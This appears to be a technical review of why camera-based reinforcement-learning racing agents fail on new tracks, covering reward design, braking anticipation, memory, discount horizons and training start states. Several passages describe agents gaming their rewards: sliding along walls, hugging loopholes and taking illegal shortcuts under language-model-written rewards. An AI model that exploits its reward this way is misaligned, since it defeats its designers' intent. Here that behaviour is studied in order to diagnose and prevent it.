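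Over a fixed stretch of road, speed does not raise the total reward, because a car that drives twice as fast earns twice as much per frame but spends half as many frames there. Driving faster raises the agent's return only because it covers more road within the period that counts towards that return. According to Knox and colleagues, the rally agent used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 33 milliseconds, which makes that period about 3.3 seconds.

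Knox and colleagues classify the rally agent's habit of staying in the middle of the road as a learned loophole. An agent that does the same on an unseen track is doing what training rewarded, so its slow line through a bend is not by itself a failure to generalise.

A camera-only agent can learn a racing line when the reward allows it. In *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, Bári and Palkovics (2025) rewarded progress along one TORCS track and penalised the agent when leaving the track or damaging the car ended the run. The agent learned to approach bends from the outside, cut to the inside and run wide on the exit. It also trained for about a billion steps, roughly seven times as many as the rally agent, so the reward may not be the only reason the two agents drive differently.

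### Making contact expensive

The Gran Turismo agents also earn reward for progress, measured by projecting the car's position onto the centre line. This measure slightly favours the inside of a bend. On a bend whose centre line has a radius of 50 m, a car 4 m inside that line gains 1.09 m of progress for every metre it drives. The camera-based agent in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Imamura, Seno and colleagues, 2021) learned to only just clear the inner wall in most corners.

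Without a penalty for contact, progress rewards have the same weakness as $v\cos\alpha$. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents did not brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls instead. A fixed penalty did not solve the problem. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. The researchers settled on a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

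$$r_t = r_t^{\text{progress}} - \begin{cases} c\,v^2 & \text{if the car touches a wall} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Doubling the speed doubles the progress per step but quadruples the penalty, so a fast scrape costs much more than a slow one.

Vasco and colleagues used separate penalties for touching a wall and for having at least three tyres outside the track limits. Each penalty equals the time spent in that state during the step, multiplied by the car's speed and a weight of 10. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so if the progress term is in the same units, the penalty for each metre driven off the course or against a wall is about ten times the reward for a metre of progress.

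The off-course penalty discourages the agent from cutting corners, and the wall penalty discourages it from using walls to change direction quickly. Neither penalty depends on the car's distance from the middle of the track, so the agent can use its full width. In one chicane at Monza, the agent drove closer to the track limits than the fastest human player and gained 0.24 seconds.

Designers can also discourage collisions by ending the episode, which deprives the agent of all later reward. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which trained a camera-based racing drone, used this method after explicit penalties for hitting gates had hindered learning and brought no benefit. In the rally game, a glancing collision did not end the run or carry a penalty, so the agent lost only speed.

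A tester should check how each task penalises collisions before comparing collision counts. In the FormulaOne task of the simulator Safety-Gymnasium, for example, wall contact has a cost of 0 at the easiest level and 1 at the next, according to *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026).

It is still easy to write a reward that fails to rule out unwanted driving. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards from the instruction to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Some agents trained on these rewards took illegal shortcuts. All ten final agents stayed within the limits on time off the course and in contact with other cars when a person commented on the agents' driving between rounds of design, but only three of ten did when a language model supplied the comments. The agents trained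 and raced on the same track, so unfamiliar roads did not cause these violations.

### The weaving car in Learn-to-Race

The Learn-to-Race challenge adapted its default reward from the one used by Fuchs and colleagues. It combined progress along the centre line with an incentive to stay within the track's boundaries. Mares and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents with this reward before abandoning the approach. Their car strongly favoured the middle of the track and weaved from side to side as it tried to stay there.

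A car can earn a reward for progress along the centre line without staying on it, and Fuchs and colleagues' agent used the whole width of the track. The weaving may therefore have come from the organisers' changes to the reward or from too little training.

Mares and colleagues added two penalties. The paper appears to swap the symbols for speed and steering, but the intended steering penalty is probably

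$$-\frac{\text{speed} \times \text{steering}^4}{10}$$

where a steering value of 1 is full lock. Half lock costs only a sixteenth as much as full lock at the same speed. Small corrections are thus almost free, while a car that has to hold full lock through a hairpin pays at every step. Vasco and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising changes in the steering angle instead of the angle itself.

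The other penalty was for time. At every step the agent lost $t^{1/4}/100$, where $t$ is the time since it entered the current segment of the track. The loss per step grew slowly, from 0.01 after one second to 0.02 after sixteen, and kept growing for as long as the car stayed in the segment.

With these penalties the agents came to earn positive returns consistently, but they still committed infractions. This was probably because they had not learned to drive well enough, rather than because infractions increased their reward or because they failed to generalise. The reward already discouraged leaving the track, and the agents were driving on a track where they had practised.

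### Comparing collisions at the same speed

To find out whether a new track causes extra collisions, a tester should compare collision rates on training and unseen tracks at the same speed. Suppose an agent has 5 collisions per kilometre on its training tracks at an average of 70 km/h, and 8 on an unseen track whose long straights let it average 85 km/h. The tester then limits the car's speed on the unseen track so that it averages 70 km/h there too. If the rate falls to 5, the higher speed caused the extra collisions, but if it stays at 8, something else about the track is responsible. Comparing bends of similar radius at similar entry speeds is fairer still.

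The unseen track may also be harder for any driver. To check this, the tester can use the same reward to train a specialist agent on that track alone. If the specialist also makes 8 hits per kilometre at the same speed, the original agent is no worse than one trained on that track. If the specialist makes 5, the original agent's 3 extra hits per kilometre are a failure to generalise.

Fuchs and colleagues moved a trained agent to a new track with the same car, though their agent used distance and curvature measurements instead of a camera. It drove the straights and gentle bends without touching a wall but got stuck in a hairpin and could not finish. Another agent, trained on that track with the same reward, began slowing about 100 metres before the hairpin and beat the best lap among more than 52,000 human players. The reward discouraged wall contact and the hairpin was drivable, so the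 first agent failed to generalise.

The loophole test of Knox and colleagues can be applied to individual collisions. Suppose a car clips a rail and drops to a speed of 18 for 30 frames, then returns to 25 for another 30. Under $v\cos\alpha$ it earns 1,290 over the 60 frames, more than the 1,200 earned by a car that brakes to 20 throughout. Under $v(\cos\alpha - d)$, if the first car spends 10 of its slow frames against the rail at $d = 0.8$, its total falls to 1,146 and braking earns more.

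If avoiding a collision would have earned the agent less reward, the collision is faithful pursuit of the reward, not a generalisation failure. Sliding along the rail under $v\cos\alpha$ fits this description on any track, and illegal shortcuts probably do when the reward does not penalise them enough. The main rally agent's other collisions are harder to classify. They became less frequent during training because each one slowed the car, so some were probably mistakes that reduced its reward. But the agent made them on familiar roads too, so collisions on a new track would be evidence that the track had caused it to fail only if they were more frequent than on familiar roads, at the same speed and on comparable bends.

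## Lack of anticipation: late braking and poor cornering lines

Some collisions happen because the car brakes too late. A driver who anticipates a bend slows down on the straight and moves to the outside of the road, so that the car can take a wider arc. An agent may fail to do this because the bend is out of sight, the image is too coarse to show it, the network has no memory of what it saw earlier, or the learning signal in training did not reach back from the bend to the point where the car should have braked.

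Delayed commands and reduced grip also cause late braking and poor cornering lines, so a tester should rule them out first. When Fuchs and colleagues delayed their trained agent's responses by 100 milliseconds, it braked too late for the sharpest bend, touched the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. On tyres with less friction, it took the three sharpest bends too aggressively and touched the outer edge. The agent had driven all these bends well under the original conditions, so it had learned to anticipate them.

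### How far ahead the driver must see

The distance a car needs to slow from speed $v$ to speed $u$, with a steady deceleration $a$, is

$$s = \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2a}$$

As an illustration, take a car that travels at 40 m/s (144 km/h), has to slow to 15 m/s for a bend and can brake at 8 m/s²:

$$s = \frac{40^2 - 15^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 86 \text{ m}$$

Now suppose a hedge hides the bend until the car is 50 m away. The highest speed from which the car can still slow down in time is

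$$v = \sqrt{15^2 + 2 \times 8 \times 50} \approx 32 \text{ m/s}$$

If the agent takes a tenth of a second to respond, the limit falls to about 31 m/s. A car still travelling at 40 m/s when the bend appears will enter it at 28 m/s, even if it brakes fully from that moment. Its tyres would then have to produce about 3.6 times as much sideways force as at 15 m/s.

An agent trained only on this track can start braking 36 m before the bend comes into view because it has learned where the bend is. An agent new to the track has to slow down wherever a bend might be hidden, or risk a crash. Some of its lost time therefore comes from not knowing the track, and a fair test should not count that time as a driving fault.

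The winning Learn-to-Race entry gives a rough idea of how much a lack of anticipation slows a car, although it steered by hand-written rules. Besides the large gain in Las Vegas, teaching the car to recognise zones of the track raised its average speed from 86 to 104 km/h at Anglesey and from 133 to 147 km/h at Thruxton. Mares and colleagues explain that a single image often cannot show which zone the car is in.

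To check whether a hidden bend caused the late braking, a tester can find where the bend first enters the image and compare the remaining distance with the braking distance at the car's actual speed. If the remaining distance is shorter, the car was going too fast to brake in time once the bend was visible. Removing the hedge that hid the bend and repeating the run in the simulator should then prevent the late braking. But the hedge doesn't fully explain the crash, because a cautious driver would have approached more slowly.

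### Too few pixels

A distant bend can be hard to make out even when it is in view. In a 64-by-64 pixel image with a 90-degree field of view, taken from one metre above a flat road, a 12 m wide road is about 4.5 pixels wide at a distance of 86 m. The road surface at that distance is 0.4 pixels below the horizon, compared with 0.6 pixels at 50 m, so the surface alone barely shows how far away the bend is. Trees and barriers are easier to see because they are taller. Vasco and colleagues found that on straights their agent's steering depended mostly on distant features such as the tree line, and in chicanes it depended mostly on the nearby kerbs.

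The same researchers trained the agent on 32-by-32 images, and its lap times at Monza got worse. The smaller images also shrank the network's feature maps, which left it with fewer parameters. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the smaller network, and the researchers say a design suited to small images might do better. Lap times also don't show whether the agent braked later.

The camera agent's lap times were close to those of GT Sophy, an earlier agent that receives the exact shape of the track while driving, but it lost time to GT Sophy mostly in curves. Vasco and colleagues suggest that GT Sophy can choose a better speed as it approaches a curve. Both agents had trained on the same track with the same reward, so the camera agent could have memorised the braking points, yet it still did not match GT Sophy in the curves. GT Sophy's information is more precise and also covers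 more of the track ahead, so the comparison cannot show whether the camera agent lost time because its image was coarse or because the bend was hidden from view.

Jaritz and colleagues tried to improve their rally agent's distant vision with a network that applied its filters at every pixel instead of skipping some. They expected a clear effect on driving style, but on a single track the agent drove much like one with a smaller, coarser network and crashed in mostly the same places. On all three training tracks together, the agent with the finer network hit objects 13 per cent less often per kilometre and got 14 per cent further per run. Both networks received the same 84-by-84 image, and the finer one could not recover detail already lost from it.

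A cleaner check is to train one agent on normal images and another on images shrunk to half their width and height and then enlarged back to full size. These contain less detail but have the same number of pixels, so both agents can use the same network architecture. If the second agent brakes later for bends in plain view, resolution matters at that distance. The tester can then raise the resolution above the original to see whether braking improves further.

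### Memory: foresight or recall

Memory can help an agent anticipate in two ways, but only one carries over to a new track. An agent might glimpse a bend through a gap in the trees and brake for it after the trees have hidden it again, and this kind of foresight works on any track. An agent might also remember that it has just left a chicane and expect the hairpin that always follows on the training track. This relies on recalling a known layout, so it is useless or even harmful on an unseen track.

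An agent can anticipate familiar bends with almost no memory. Vasco and colleagues' record-breaking agent had no recurrent network (one that carries information from one time step to the next). It received the car's speed and acceleration directly, plus its last three steering angles.

Lee and colleagues added a recurrent network to a similar agent so it could race against other cars. The network updates the agent's memory, a list of 512 numbers, at every step. Training used sequences of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds of driving. Each sequence could start from the memory stored during the original run, so information could in principle last longer. Cutting the memory to 128 numbers clearly lowered performance, and an agent without the recurrent network could not overtake a single opponent.

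These results show that memory matters in traffic, where opponents move out of view and a single frame doesn't show their speed. They provide little evidence about braking for bends, because the researchers scored each version by its finishing position in 20-car races on the Tokyo track, where the agent had trained. The paper describes the memory as retaining track layouts as well as opponents' positions. If so, at least some of the information it gives the agent is remembered track layout.

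An analysis of the images showed that the agent's actions on straights depended on vanishing points, tree lines and skylines, which Lee and colleagues interpret as aids to "track localization and turn anticipation". A row of trees curving left suggests a left-hand bend on any track, but a particular gap in the trees marks a braking point only on the track where the agent learned it. These two uses look identical on the training track, so the analysis does not resolve the ambiguity either.

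A tester can separate foresight from recall by erasing the memory at chosen moments:

- **Just before the bend comes into view.** The agent can still see the bend but has lost its record of the preceding corners. Late braking now points to recall.
- **Just after the bend disappears again behind the trees.** If the agent brakes late only after this erasure, it was relying on the glimpse.
- **On the approach to a bend that stays in full view.** This is the control, since a suddenly blank memory may upset the driving by itself.

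It can also be hard to train an agent to use a glimpse of the track ahead. Lee and colleagues' critic received exact information about the track and the cars but not the actor's memory. In two runs, the car could be at the same place and speed, but in one of them a passing car had blocked the agent's only view of the next bend. The agent that saw the bend will brake in time and the other won't. The critic receives identical inputs in both runs, so it can only estimate something like the average of the two returns, which doesn't reflect the value of having seen the bend.

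*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) proves that giving the critic the actor's memory as well as the exact state removes this error. The paper tests this on a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another drone around a wall. The critic with the memory did only marginally better than one without it, so the error may often be small in practice.

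### How far back the learning signal reaches

In the 86 m example, the car has to start braking about three seconds before the bend. The agent will learn to do so only if the consequences of entering the bend too fast still count at that earlier moment. Multiplying the agent's planning range of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps by the time per step, $\Delta t$, gives its horizon in seconds:

$$T = \frac{\Delta t}{1 - \gamma} = \frac{0.1 \text{ s}}{1 - 0.9896} \approx 9.6 \text{ s}$$

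The two camera-based Gran Turismo 7 agents use these values. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but a reward 9.6 seconds away has only about 37 per cent of its full weight.

| Agent | Discount factor | Time per step | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally agent, according to Knox and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 3.3 s |
| Fuchs and colleagues, faster car | 0.982 | 0.1 s | 5.6 s |
| Vasco and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | 0.9896 | 0.1 s | 9.6 s |

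By Knox and colleagues' figures, the rally agent has almost the same discount factor as the Gran Turismo 7 agents, but its horizon is only a third as long because its steps are shorter. Comparing discount factors without accounting for step length is therefore misleading.

A simple calculation shows how the horizon affects braking. Suppose the reward per second equals the car's speed, a crash ends the run, and a car that gets through the bend averages 25 m/s afterwards. Starting 86 m before the bend, the discounted returns are:

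| Horizon | Brake in time | Stay at 40 m/s and crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 33 | 35 |
| 3.3 s | 91 | 63 |
| 9.6 s | 248 | 77 |

With a one-second horizon, crashing earns more reward than braking. The rally agent's 3.3-second horizon would be long enough in this example, but in the rally game a car could hit the rail and carry on, so it lost less reward by braking late. Fuchs and colleagues say they added a wall penalty because the bias towards short-term reward weakened the incentive to brake.

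The horizon also affects the line through a bend. A driver may enter slowly to leave faster, and the gain builds up along the next straight. If that straight lasts eight seconds, an agent leaving the bend with a 3.3-second horizon values the gain at about 38 per cent of its full amount, while one with a 9.6-second horizon values it at about 68 per cent. The agent with the shorter horizon therefore has less reason to give up entry speed.

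A long horizon helps less if the critic cannot predict the track ahead. Vasco and colleagues gave their critic the shape of the track up to six seconds ahead at the car's current speed. When they tried shorter ranges at Monza, performance was slightly better with four seconds than with six, but became unreliable with two. At 40 m/s, two seconds covers 80 m, slightly less than the 86 m braking distance in the example. When braking should begin, such a critic would have no direct information about the bend, although on a familiar track it might identify its location from the nearby edges.

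The actor received the same kind of image in all three versions, so the differences in performance must come from training. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that a weak learning signal is a separate cause of poor performance. Replacing the critic's track information with images also made the agent slower, and one of those training runs produced no useful driving. But the researchers tested every agent on the track it had trained on, and they measured lap times instead of braking points.

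A tester can first check for this cause on the training tracks. A short horizon or a critic with too little range would make the agent brake late there too, even for bends in full view. If the agent brakes in time for similar bends in training, the signal evidently reached far enough. If it brakes late, the tester can retrain it with a longer horizon and change nothing else. The tester can also plot the critic's estimate as the car approaches a bend too fast. If the estimate drops only when it is too late to brake, that suggests the critic is the problem.

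### Why the rally car kept to the middle

Jaritz and colleagues attributed their car's failure to take bends on the inside to a lack of anticipation. But their reward also penalised the car for leaving the middle of the road. Even an agent with perfect foresight could have kept to the middle, so the experiment does not show whether the failure came from a lack of anticipation or from the reward.

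Other details of the experiment give rough evidence about the four causes. The agent had a recurrent memory, so a complete lack of memory was not the problem. However, the algorithm updated the network after at most five steps, or a sixth of a second. If it trained the memory over the same short stretches, as is usual, the agent had little direct training in remembering a glimpse for several seconds. The finer network changed the driving style very little, which is weak evidence that coarse vision was not a cause. The 3.3-second horizon may have limited how much the agent valued a fast exit.

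The set of commands available to the agent may also have contributed. Of the 32 commands, 18 press the accelerator and only one applies the ordinary brake. Four more use the handbrake. An agent that picks commands at random accelerates in 56 per cent of steps and uses the ordinary brake in 3 per cent, so early in training it gets little practice at slowing down. Even a trained agent cannot brake gently or steer while using the ordinary brake, because that command always brakes fully with the wheels straight.

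The braking point would be better evidence of anticipation than the cornering line, because a car that stays in the middle of the track still has to slow down for the bend. The paper doesn't report braking points, but it does say that the car often crashed on the snow track when it rushed ahead. This suggests trouble choosing a speed, though the slippery surface could also explain the crashes.

To test the reward explanation, one could train the same network with a reward that applies no penalty until the car leaves the road. If the agent then moved to the outside before bends and cut to the inside, the original reward probably caused the central line. Jaritz and colleagues trained an agent with such a reward, but they reported how often it hit things, not which line it took.

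### Late braking with the bend in plain view

An agent can misjudge a bend on an unseen track even when it has all the information it needs. *Formula RL* tested whether extra information about the road ahead would help by giving some agents the curvature of the racing line 20, 40, 60 and 80 m ahead, recorded on an earlier slow lap. On the Aalborg track, where the agents trained, this cut the best lap time from about 67 to 63 seconds. It made the agent 1.4 per cent faster on one of the two unseen tracks and 1.2 per cent slower on the other.

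These results do not necessarily show that the agents could use the preview only on a track they knew, because *Formula RL* used different versions of the agents for the two comparisons. For the unseen tracks, the researchers chose versions that could finish all three tracks, and the preview improved their lap time at Aalborg itself by less than 1 per cent. These versions may not have learned to use the preview well on any track.

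The hairpin that stopped Fuchs and colleagues' agent on a new track is a clearer case. The agent received the curvature of the road from 1.0 to 2.8 seconds ahead, or up to 112 m at 40 m/s. The specialist trained on that track had the same inputs and reward and slowed down in time, so the inputs were sufficient and the reward could teach an agent to use them. The transferred agent had never practised on a bend of that shape and could not generalise to it. The paper doesn't report whether it braked late or steered badly, but either would be a capability failure. Practice on tighter bends would probably have helped this agent more than a longer view of the road.

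## Where training episodes start

An agent can learn only from the situations it meets in training, which depend on the tracks and on where each episode begins. Researchers call the choice of a starting position, heading and speed "initialisation", and the range of these starting states the "start-state distribution". Initialisation here does not refer to the network's initial weights.

### What the start line leaves out

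Suppose a rally stage has ten bends, every episode begins at the start line and a crash ends the episode. Early in training, the agent gets through each bend with a probability of 70 per cent. Of 1,000 episodes, all reach the first bend, but only

$$1000 \times 0.7^9 \approx 40$$

reach the tenth. The agent therefore gets 25 times as much practice at the first bend as at the last. If each episode began just before a randomly chosen bend instead, the agent would attempt the first bend about 100 times and the tenth about 324 times.

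Once the agent can finish the stage, it practises every bend equally often, but it reaches each one on nearly the same line and at nearly the same speed. The car is rarely at the edge of the road, pointing 20 degrees off course or moving slowly after a spin. Random actions during training produce some of these states, but mostly mild ones. On an unseen track, one misjudged bend can put the car in a position the agent has hardly ever had to recover from.

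There is also a theoretical reason to spread the starts. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an upper bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bound is proportional to

$$\max_s \frac{\rho^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where $\rho^*(s)$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts there. If the best driver spends 3 per cent of a lap in a hairpin and 1 per cent of episodes start there, the ratio for the hairpin is 3. If no episode starts there, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent may still learn the hairpin by driving to it, so an infinite ratio does not predict failure. The bound also covers only the training track.

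### Random checkpoints in the rally game

Jaritz and colleagues started their rally cars at random checkpoints on the training tracks, always from a standstill, and returned them to a random checkpoint after each crash. For comparison, they trained a similar network whose cars always started at the beginning of the track. They then measured how much of each track the cars had explored.

On the coast track, the easiest of the three, both versions explored everything, but the version with random checkpoints did so sooner. Random checkpoints increased exploration by 32.20 per cent on the snow track and by 65.19 per cent on the mountain track.

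Both figures measure coverage of the training tracks, which favours random checkpoints because a car can start beyond a difficult hairpin and explore the road after it without ever getting through the hairpin. The researchers had rejected track completion as a measure because it has the opposite bias. A car that starts halfway round can complete at most half the track.

Jaritz and colleagues also claim that agents which always begin at the start line drive their training tracks better but generalise worse. They cite the exploration experiment as proof, but it did not include a held-out track. They had two held-out tracks but report no results for a start-line agent on either. The claim is plausible, and they could have tested it by running both agents on those two tracks.

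Starting episodes at random checkpoints also provides little of the missing recovery practice. The agent learns to pull away from many places, but no episode begins with the car moving fast on a bad line.

### Taking over from another driver

Simulated walking robots can perform very badly from unfamiliar starting states. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained some robots from a nearly fixed posture and others from a wide range of postures. When they tested two-legged walkers from joint angles drawn from half of the full range, the walker trained from the nearly fixed posture scored 199, while one trained on the wider range scored 1,792.

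Most of the robots learned more slowly and reached lower scores with wider starts. Wider starts also made little difference to one robot, the HalfCheetah, which scored about 2,100 with narrow training and 2,000 with wide training. Reda and colleagues suggest that this robot is so stable on the ground that it soon settles into similar postures wherever it starts. A stationary car is stable too, but a car sliding at speed is more like the walker. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents generalised less well as the test starts moved further from the training starts.

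*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested agents from more natural starting states. One trained agent controlled a robot for part of a run, then another took over. The handovers used only states from high-scoring runs, so a competent agent should have been able to continue.

Humanoid robots trained with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 81.6 per cent of runs where they took over from another PPO agent. Four-legged robots, which are harder to knock over, did much better.

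Lan and colleagues then changed where training episodes began. Some started from states the agent had visited earlier in training, favouring those where the critic now expected a low return. For humanoids trained with soft actor-critic, this cut the failure rate after a handover from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent without harming ordinary performance. Adding starts from other agents' runs was less reliable. With one other agent, the failure rate rose to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because the robot overfitted to that agent's way of running, but with eight it fell to 11.4 per cent.

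A tester can run the same check on a driving agent by starting it from positions and speeds taken from other drivers' laps of its training track. The agent already knows the layout, so if it crashes, it lacks the skill to recover, which is a capability failure.

The starting states have to be recoverable. A car placed five metres before a hairpin at 200 km/h will crash whatever the agent does, so the agent learns little from the episode. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoided this by taking starting states from feasible movements and adding some random variation. For a car, the states could come from recorded laps, with small random changes to position, heading and speed.

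### Habits that work only on the usual line

An agent trained from a narrow range of starts can also learn to rely on the wrong information. Racing drivers approach a right-hand bend from the left side of the road and a left-hand bend from the right. Once an agent has learned to do this, it can infer which way to turn from the car's position and rely less on the shape of the bend. On an unseen track, the agent may misjudge a corner and still be on the left when it reaches a left-hand bend. An agent that relies on position would then steer the wrong way.

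This hypothetical agent has fallen into policy confounding, because its own driving created the correlation between position and direction. *Bad Habits* gives a formal definition. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the information that the agent retains about situation $s$. A policy $\pi$ confounds this information if, for some situation and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

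or if the probabilities of what happens next differ in the same way. The left side is the reward for the action in situations that the policy normally visits. The "do" on the right means that someone sets the retained information directly, so that every situation that fits it counts, including those the policy never visits. In the driving example, the retained information is "the car is on the left" and the action is "steer right". On the agent's usual laps, this action always pays. If someone places the car on the left before bends in both directions, it pays only before the right-hand ones.

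The paper demonstrates the effect in a small grid maze, the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals the agent should visit at the far end. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it. It gains 1 point for the correct goal, and loses 1 point for the wrong goal and 0.1 at every step.

In a maze, a trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. To test the agent, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made it slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal, although both paths had been available in training. The researchers call the ability to cope with such detours out-of-trajectory generalisation, because the situations are the same as in training but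 the agent reaches them by an unusual route.

PPO learns only from what its current policy does, whereas DQN also learns from a store of past experience. DQN agents with a store of 100,000 steps continued to choose correctly, but with only 10,000 steps the store soon filled with nearly identical routes and performance fell. Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the failure.

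Random actions did not help in another grid world, Key2Door, which is closer to the start-line problem. The agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Every training episode starts near the key, so the agent always has it by the time it approaches the door. PPO agents failed when the researchers started them near the door without the key. Starting some training episodes this way would break the correlation between being near the door and having the key, just as starting a car on either side of the road would break the one between position and direction. The paper does not report testing this.

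It also leaves open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings. The rally agent's algorithm, like PPO, learns only from recent driving, so the agent may be more at risk than the Gran Turismo agent of Vasco and colleagues, whose store held 2.5 million steps, or about 69 hours of driving. But a large store gives little protection if nearly all its laps are alike.

### Giving more weight to rare cases

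Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that training with the advantage, the surplus over the critic's estimate, can weaken policy confounding. Suau proved that the advantage can be written as

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $P$ is the probability of that combination among all the situations and actions that look the same to the agent, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return of the others. More common combinations have smaller weights.

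For example, suppose an agent in Key2Door pays attention only to its location and is standing next to the door. Moving towards the door has an expected return of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of choosing the best action at each step | Visits without the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 90% | Less than 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

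If the algorithm uses raw returns, the common case strongly reinforces moving towards the door, and the rare case does nothing to discourage it. If it uses advantages, the common case has almost no effect once the agent is skilled, while the rare case strongly discourages moving to the door without the key.

In Suau's experiments, PPO agents coped with the new starting position when trained with advantages, but not when trained with raw returns. However, most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of data to a standard size, which removes the extra weight on rare cases. Agents trained with rescaled advantages also failed. This rescaling probably explains why PPO failed in *Bad Habits* even though it used advantages.

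The advantage cannot give weight to a case that never occurs, so it does not replace varied starting points. Suau tested the idea only in three grid worlds and drew no conclusion about more complex environments, which would include driving from camera images.

### From new positions to new layouts

Coping with unfamiliar positions on a familiar track is a different problem from driving a new track. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) separates the two by whether an agent could reach the test situation during training. A car can get from Monza's start line to a standstill across the track at the first chicane, but no sequence of commands will take it to Spa.

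The researchers trained agents in grid worlds with four rooms, using 40 starting states that differed in layout, goal and the agent's position. Some agents explored at random for longer than others. Longer exploration improved test results both from 40 new positions in the familiar layouts and from 40 positions in new layouts, but had little effect on training scores.

This is encouraging because varied starts, like exploration, expose an agent to more positions. But the agents had already trained on a variety of layouts, so the experiment does not show that more positions would help an agent that has seen only one layout.

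*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why varied starts might help in places the agent could never have reached during training. Its agents had to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. In training, each background colour was paired with a different starting arm, so the agent could tell which way to move from the colour alone. Ordinary PPO agents learned the training tasks but often failed when the background was a new colour.

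The researchers then began each episode with up to eight random moves before the main agent took over and started learning. The agent had to move in every direction against every colour, so colour no longer predicted the right move. It did significantly better with colours it had never seen than it had without the random moves.

The results were mixed in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. After training on 200 levels, agents with the exploration phase did about as well as ordinary agents on unseen levels in 11 of the games. They appeared to do better in three and slightly worse in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration method did not produce varied enough starts. The exploration phase also used part of the training budget.

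Varying where episodes start may matter less when an agent trains on many tasks. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared two ways of choosing starting states for agents trained on 50 tasks. Starting from a narrower range of states slowed learning but did not significantly change the study's conclusions.

### Wide starts on a single track

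The Gran Turismo agent of Vasco and colleagues had a much wider range of starts than the rally agent.

| Start rule | Position | Heading | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start line | Always the same | Along the track | Usually zero |
| Rally agent | Random checkpoint | Not reported | Zero |
| Gran Turismo agent | Anywhere on the track, or just beyond either edge | Towards the centre line 30 m ahead | Random, from 0 to about 105 km/h |

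"Just beyond" means within 5 per cent of the track's width. On a 12 m wide straight, a car that starts at the edge points only about 11 degrees away from the direction of the track, and always towards the middle. Even with these starts, no episode begins with the car sideways or heading off the road.

Episodes last 150 seconds, so if the car needs five seconds to get back to its usual line, it spends only about 3 per cent of the episode away from that line. Shorter episodes would make recovery a larger share of training. Lan and colleagues kept the runs from their added starts short because failures usually came soon after the handover.

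Vasco and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their three tracks. The Monza agent sees the same bends in the same order in every episode, wherever it starts. If the track has no tight hairpin, the agent can't practise one from any starting position. The researchers also found signs that the agent used the fixed layout to work out where it was. They leave generalisation to future work and propose training on several tracks. They did not test the agents on an unseen track, so it is unknown how much the wide spread of starts would have helped there.

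More training on the same track would not remove this limit. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent would learn only its training task. Whether that is enough for the test task depends on how similar the two tasks are. Varied starts can teach an agent to recover from mistakes on the roads it knows, but they cannot replace training on varied tracks.

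### How to separate the effects of starts and tracks

No driving study covered here varies both how episodes start and the number of training tracks, then tests the agents on unseen tracks. Such an experiment could compare starting at the start line, at random checkpoints from a standstill, and at random recoverable positions, headings and speeds. It could train agents under each start rule on 1, 10 or 100 tracks from the same generator. With five agents per combination, it would need 45 training runs.

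All agents should have the same reward, network, episode length and total number of training steps. Episodes have to be long enough for a full lap, or the agents that always begin at the start line would never see the later bends. After training, each agent drives 100 unseen tracks from the start line. A separate test from awkward positions would measure recovery, but its results should not count towards the comparison because agents trained from a wide range of positions have already practised recovering.

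The table gives invented completion rates on the unseen tracks for three possible outcomes.

| 1 track, start line | 1 track, wide starts | 100 tracks, start line | 100 tracks, wide starts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 60% | 80% | Both help, but wide starts cannot replace varied tracks |
| 10% | 15% | 79% | 80% | With enough tracks, the start rule hardly matters |
| 10% | 60% | 62% | 80% | Wide starts can do much of the work of varied tracks |

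The existing evidence makes the last outcome the least likely, but it comes mostly from grid worlds and walking robots.

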